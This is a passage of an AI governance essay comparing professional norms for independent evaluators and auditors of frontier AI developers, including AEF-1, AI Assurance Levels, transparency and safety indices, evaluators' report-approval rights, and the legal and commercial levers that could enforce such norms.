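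Medical journals got faster results by threatening to reject papers. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Between May and October 2005, as the deadline passed, the number of trials on the main American registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714. In 2007 Congress widened the legal duty to register trials. The editors had leverage because researchers needed to publish in their journals. An AI developer can publish its own system card, so no editor has the same leverage over it.

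### Five attempts to grade developers and evaluators

The main candidate norms in AI come from evaluators, academics and campaigners. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum of that name as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. The forum released its first standard, AEF-1, at a launch event with speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND. On 18 September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, the forum published a letter setting conditions for such evaluators. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it.

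Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits. The other two candidates are scorecards: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

| Norm | What it classifies | How it is scored | What follows from a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 letter | The terms on which a developer admits embedded evaluators | No score, only conditions | Public criticism |
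| AEF-1 | How independently and openly an evaluator worked | Conditions the evaluator meets or does not | Readers have reason to trust the evaluation less |
| AI Assurance Levels | How much confidence an audit deserves | Levels 1 to 4, by depth of access, breadth of scope and reliance on the company's word | A weaker claim for the audit |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What a developer discloses | 100 indicators, each met or not met | A low public ranking |
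| AI Safety Index | A developer's safety practices | Letter grades from a panel of experts | A low public grade |

According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter's signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's own assessors. They also wanted evaluators to have access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, and each company to have evaluators with different specialities. OpenAI's November agreements fall short of this because they don't let assessors talk freely to staff outside an approved list.

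Comparing evaluators' access with that of a company's own assessors avoids the need to define adequate access. An outsider only has to check what the two groups can see. But a company that withholds information from its own risk team could meet this condition by withholding it from the evaluators too, which is a good reason to ask for access to the board as well.

The assurance levels apply to audits rather than to developers' conduct. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They propose level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

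This way of grading doesn't require the auditor to judge a developer's motives. A developer that withholds its incident logs may have a good reason, and outsiders could argue about it for months. The auditor can still report that, without the logs, the audit reached only level 1, so readers know how much to rely on it.

### AEF-1 and the right to approve a report

Anthropic told Reuters in October 2026 that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluation firms that are new to it, while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with the company. This lawful practice can be used to test how well a professional norm classifies conduct.

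SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, lists five headings from the standard and explains how it meets each one. Suppose Anthropic has the right to approve reports, and has so far approved one and removed only a genuine trade secret. Two assessors apply SecureBio's list to that right. Assessor A judges the power Anthropic holds, while assessor B judges how Anthropic has used it.

| Heading in AEF-1 | SecureBio's commitment | Assessor A | Assessor B |
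|---|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Seek models close to their released form, and versions without safeguards | Not affected | Not affected |
| Conflicts of interest | No developer has organisational or financial control over the work | Fail: a veto over the report is control | Pass: the company does not fund or manage the evaluator |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls its methods, analysis and write-up | Fail: it needs permission to publish its own write-up | Fail, for the same reason |
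| Transparent methods and results | Publish the tests, the results and the time available | Fail: the company could remove any of these | Pass: the report included them |
| Sensitive information | The developer has no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings | Fail: nothing in Anthropic's description limits approval to secrets | Pass: it removed only a secret |

The hypothetical assessors agree on two of the five headings, including the most important one, that an evaluator who needs permission to publish does not control its own report. Their disagreements on the other three have a single cause, which a scoring rule could remove if it required assessors to judge the power a developer holds and to count undisclosed terms against the developer. Under that rule, Anthropic's approval right would fail four headings. Its agreement with METR, which allows narrow redactions but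 no veto, would probably pass those four. A professional norm can therefore distinguish between two equally lawful arrangements.

SecureBio is among the evaluators that need Anthropic's approval to publish, yet it has committed to keeping control of its public reports. Either the approval right is narrower in practice than it sounds, or SecureBio accepted terms below its own standard. Publishing the relevant clause would show which is true.

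The test also shows that AEF-1, at least as SecureBio applies it, mostly places duties on the evaluator. SecureBio promises to disclose how long it had with a model and whether a lack of time affected its judgement about risk. It kept the first part of that promise by disclosing that it had four days with Astra. OpenAI, which set the four days, broke no commitment of its own. A norm could classify the developer's conduct only if it specified how much time developers must give evaluators.

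Real assessors can agree more often than the invented pair if their questions are narrow. For the first Transparency Index, in 2023, two researchers separately scored ten companies on 100 indicators and agreed about 85 per cent of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67, which implies that they would have agreed about 55 per cent of the time by chance. By contrast, the pairs who coded articles for Birhane and colleagues' study of regulatory capture often disagreed. Assessors can judge whether a company publishes a particular fact much more easily than whether it is trying to capture its regulator.

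### Who writes the norms

Developers have written norms too. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from a body founded by leading developers, sets out its members' practices on outside assessment. It recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which lets each company decide whether to have one, so few companies could ever fail to meet the norm.

Evaluators also have an interest in these norms, since they benefit when more evaluation is required, and established groups benefit if the norms suit organisations like themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes auditing as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places, with auditors lacking shared standards and tools. A standard that assumed auditors had large legal teams could make this worse.

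Governments have begun to write their own guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Canada, the EU, Kenya, the UK and the US, issued advice for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a web page from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes that evaluators disclose at least their purpose, their methods, the model's settings, the limits of their results and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio's list includes many of the same items.

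OpenAI has also accepted several of these principles. It told Reuters that companies and assessors should agree on scope before testing and disclose conflicts, and that assessors should control their findings. A norm endorsed by a regulator, an evaluator and a developer is harder to dismiss as self-serving, and critics can hold OpenAI to it. But the three agree only on principles, and the approval clause shows how much can depend on the details.

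American accountants had a similar problem for decades, because their own professional body wrote the standards for auditing listed companies. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave that job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose standards the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI on the same model that could revoke auditors' accreditation. This body would still rely on the profession for expertise, but auditors could no longer decide by themselves what counts as a good audit.

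### High scores for disclosure

The Transparency Index measures only what a company discloses. A developer could gain points for disclosing that it had barely tested its model. This is a fair design for a transparency index, and candour is useful to outsiders, but anyone who treats the ranking as a safety ranking will be misled. In the 2025 edition, IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, although other companies were building the most capable models.

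The index has probably increased disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and its researchers found that each developer had made new information public on about 17 indicators, on average. In 2025 the average score fell to about 40. The researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the fall does not precisely measure a change in behaviour, but it is a reason not to assume that publicity works permanently.

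The AI Safety Index assesses safety more directly. In its July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential risks. These grades depend on the panel's judgement and on what companies choose to publish or tell the institute. A careful company that discloses little may therefore do badly. The institute also campaigns for stronger limits on AI, so a company with a poor grade can accuse the institute of bias, although independent experts assign the grades.

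Professional norms can address safety more directly if they cover how a test affected a developer's decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, under which a developer would explain what it tested, how, and how the results informed its decisions. A developer could still make a bad decision and describe it honestly, but outsiders would at least have something specific to criticise.

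### Penalties for ignoring a norm

The one penalty evaluators can impose themselves is refusing the work. SecureBio reserves the right to decline an evaluation if it lacks protection against harmful use of its tests. But if a careful group refuses a four-day test, the developer can hire a less careful one or release the model without outside testing.

Evaluators could stop developers from offering too little testing time by agreeing to refuse short tests, but such a pact might violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ethics rule against competitive bidding, even though the engineers argued that low bids endangered the public. A shared promise to disclose how long each test lasted would be much safer legally, and it would still expose a developer that offered very little time.

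Large customers have more power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially for use in health and defence. The norm would then become a contract term, and a company that falsely claimed to have met it could face a lawsuit. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in its federal contracts. A government might still waive the requirement for the model it most wanted.

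Insurers could demand audits too, since they lose money when a customer has an accident. Private inspection has a precedent in nineteenth-century Germany, where boiler owners set up associations to inspect steam boilers and the authorities came to accept their inspections in place of official ones. Tech Policy Press cites these associations, the forerunners of today's TÜV inspection companies, in support of a common fund through which developers would pay for independent assessments, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start it. Pooling the money would make assessors less dependent on any one client, but the Forum, as the developers' own body, should not also choose the assessors.

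Insurance is better suited to ordinary failures than to catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers therefore have the least financial reason to demand evidence about the worst risks, which is the evidence outsiders most need.

Courts can also use a norm as evidence of what a careful company would do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If a model injured someone after a four-day test, a court could consider evaluators' guidance that a test often needs at least 20 business days, and would not have to excuse the developer because short tests were normal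 in the industry. The injured person would still have to show that a longer test would probably have prevented the harm.

Legislators have started to give official status to evaluators rather than to particular norms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California enacted both of its bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five verification organisations.

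Kalkar and colleagues see an "emerging consensus" on the conditions evaluators need, citing the forum's work. They also worry that evaluation on the companies' terms is becoming normal. California's agency could help prevent this by deciding that evaluators are not independent if their clients can veto their reports. Evaluators that accepted a veto might then lose their designation. But developers don't have to use a designated organisation, so a developer that wanted a veto could hire an undesignated evaluator.

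According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit. If the state did both, a developer that refused to admit evaluators or limited an audit to terms below that standard would then be breaking the law.
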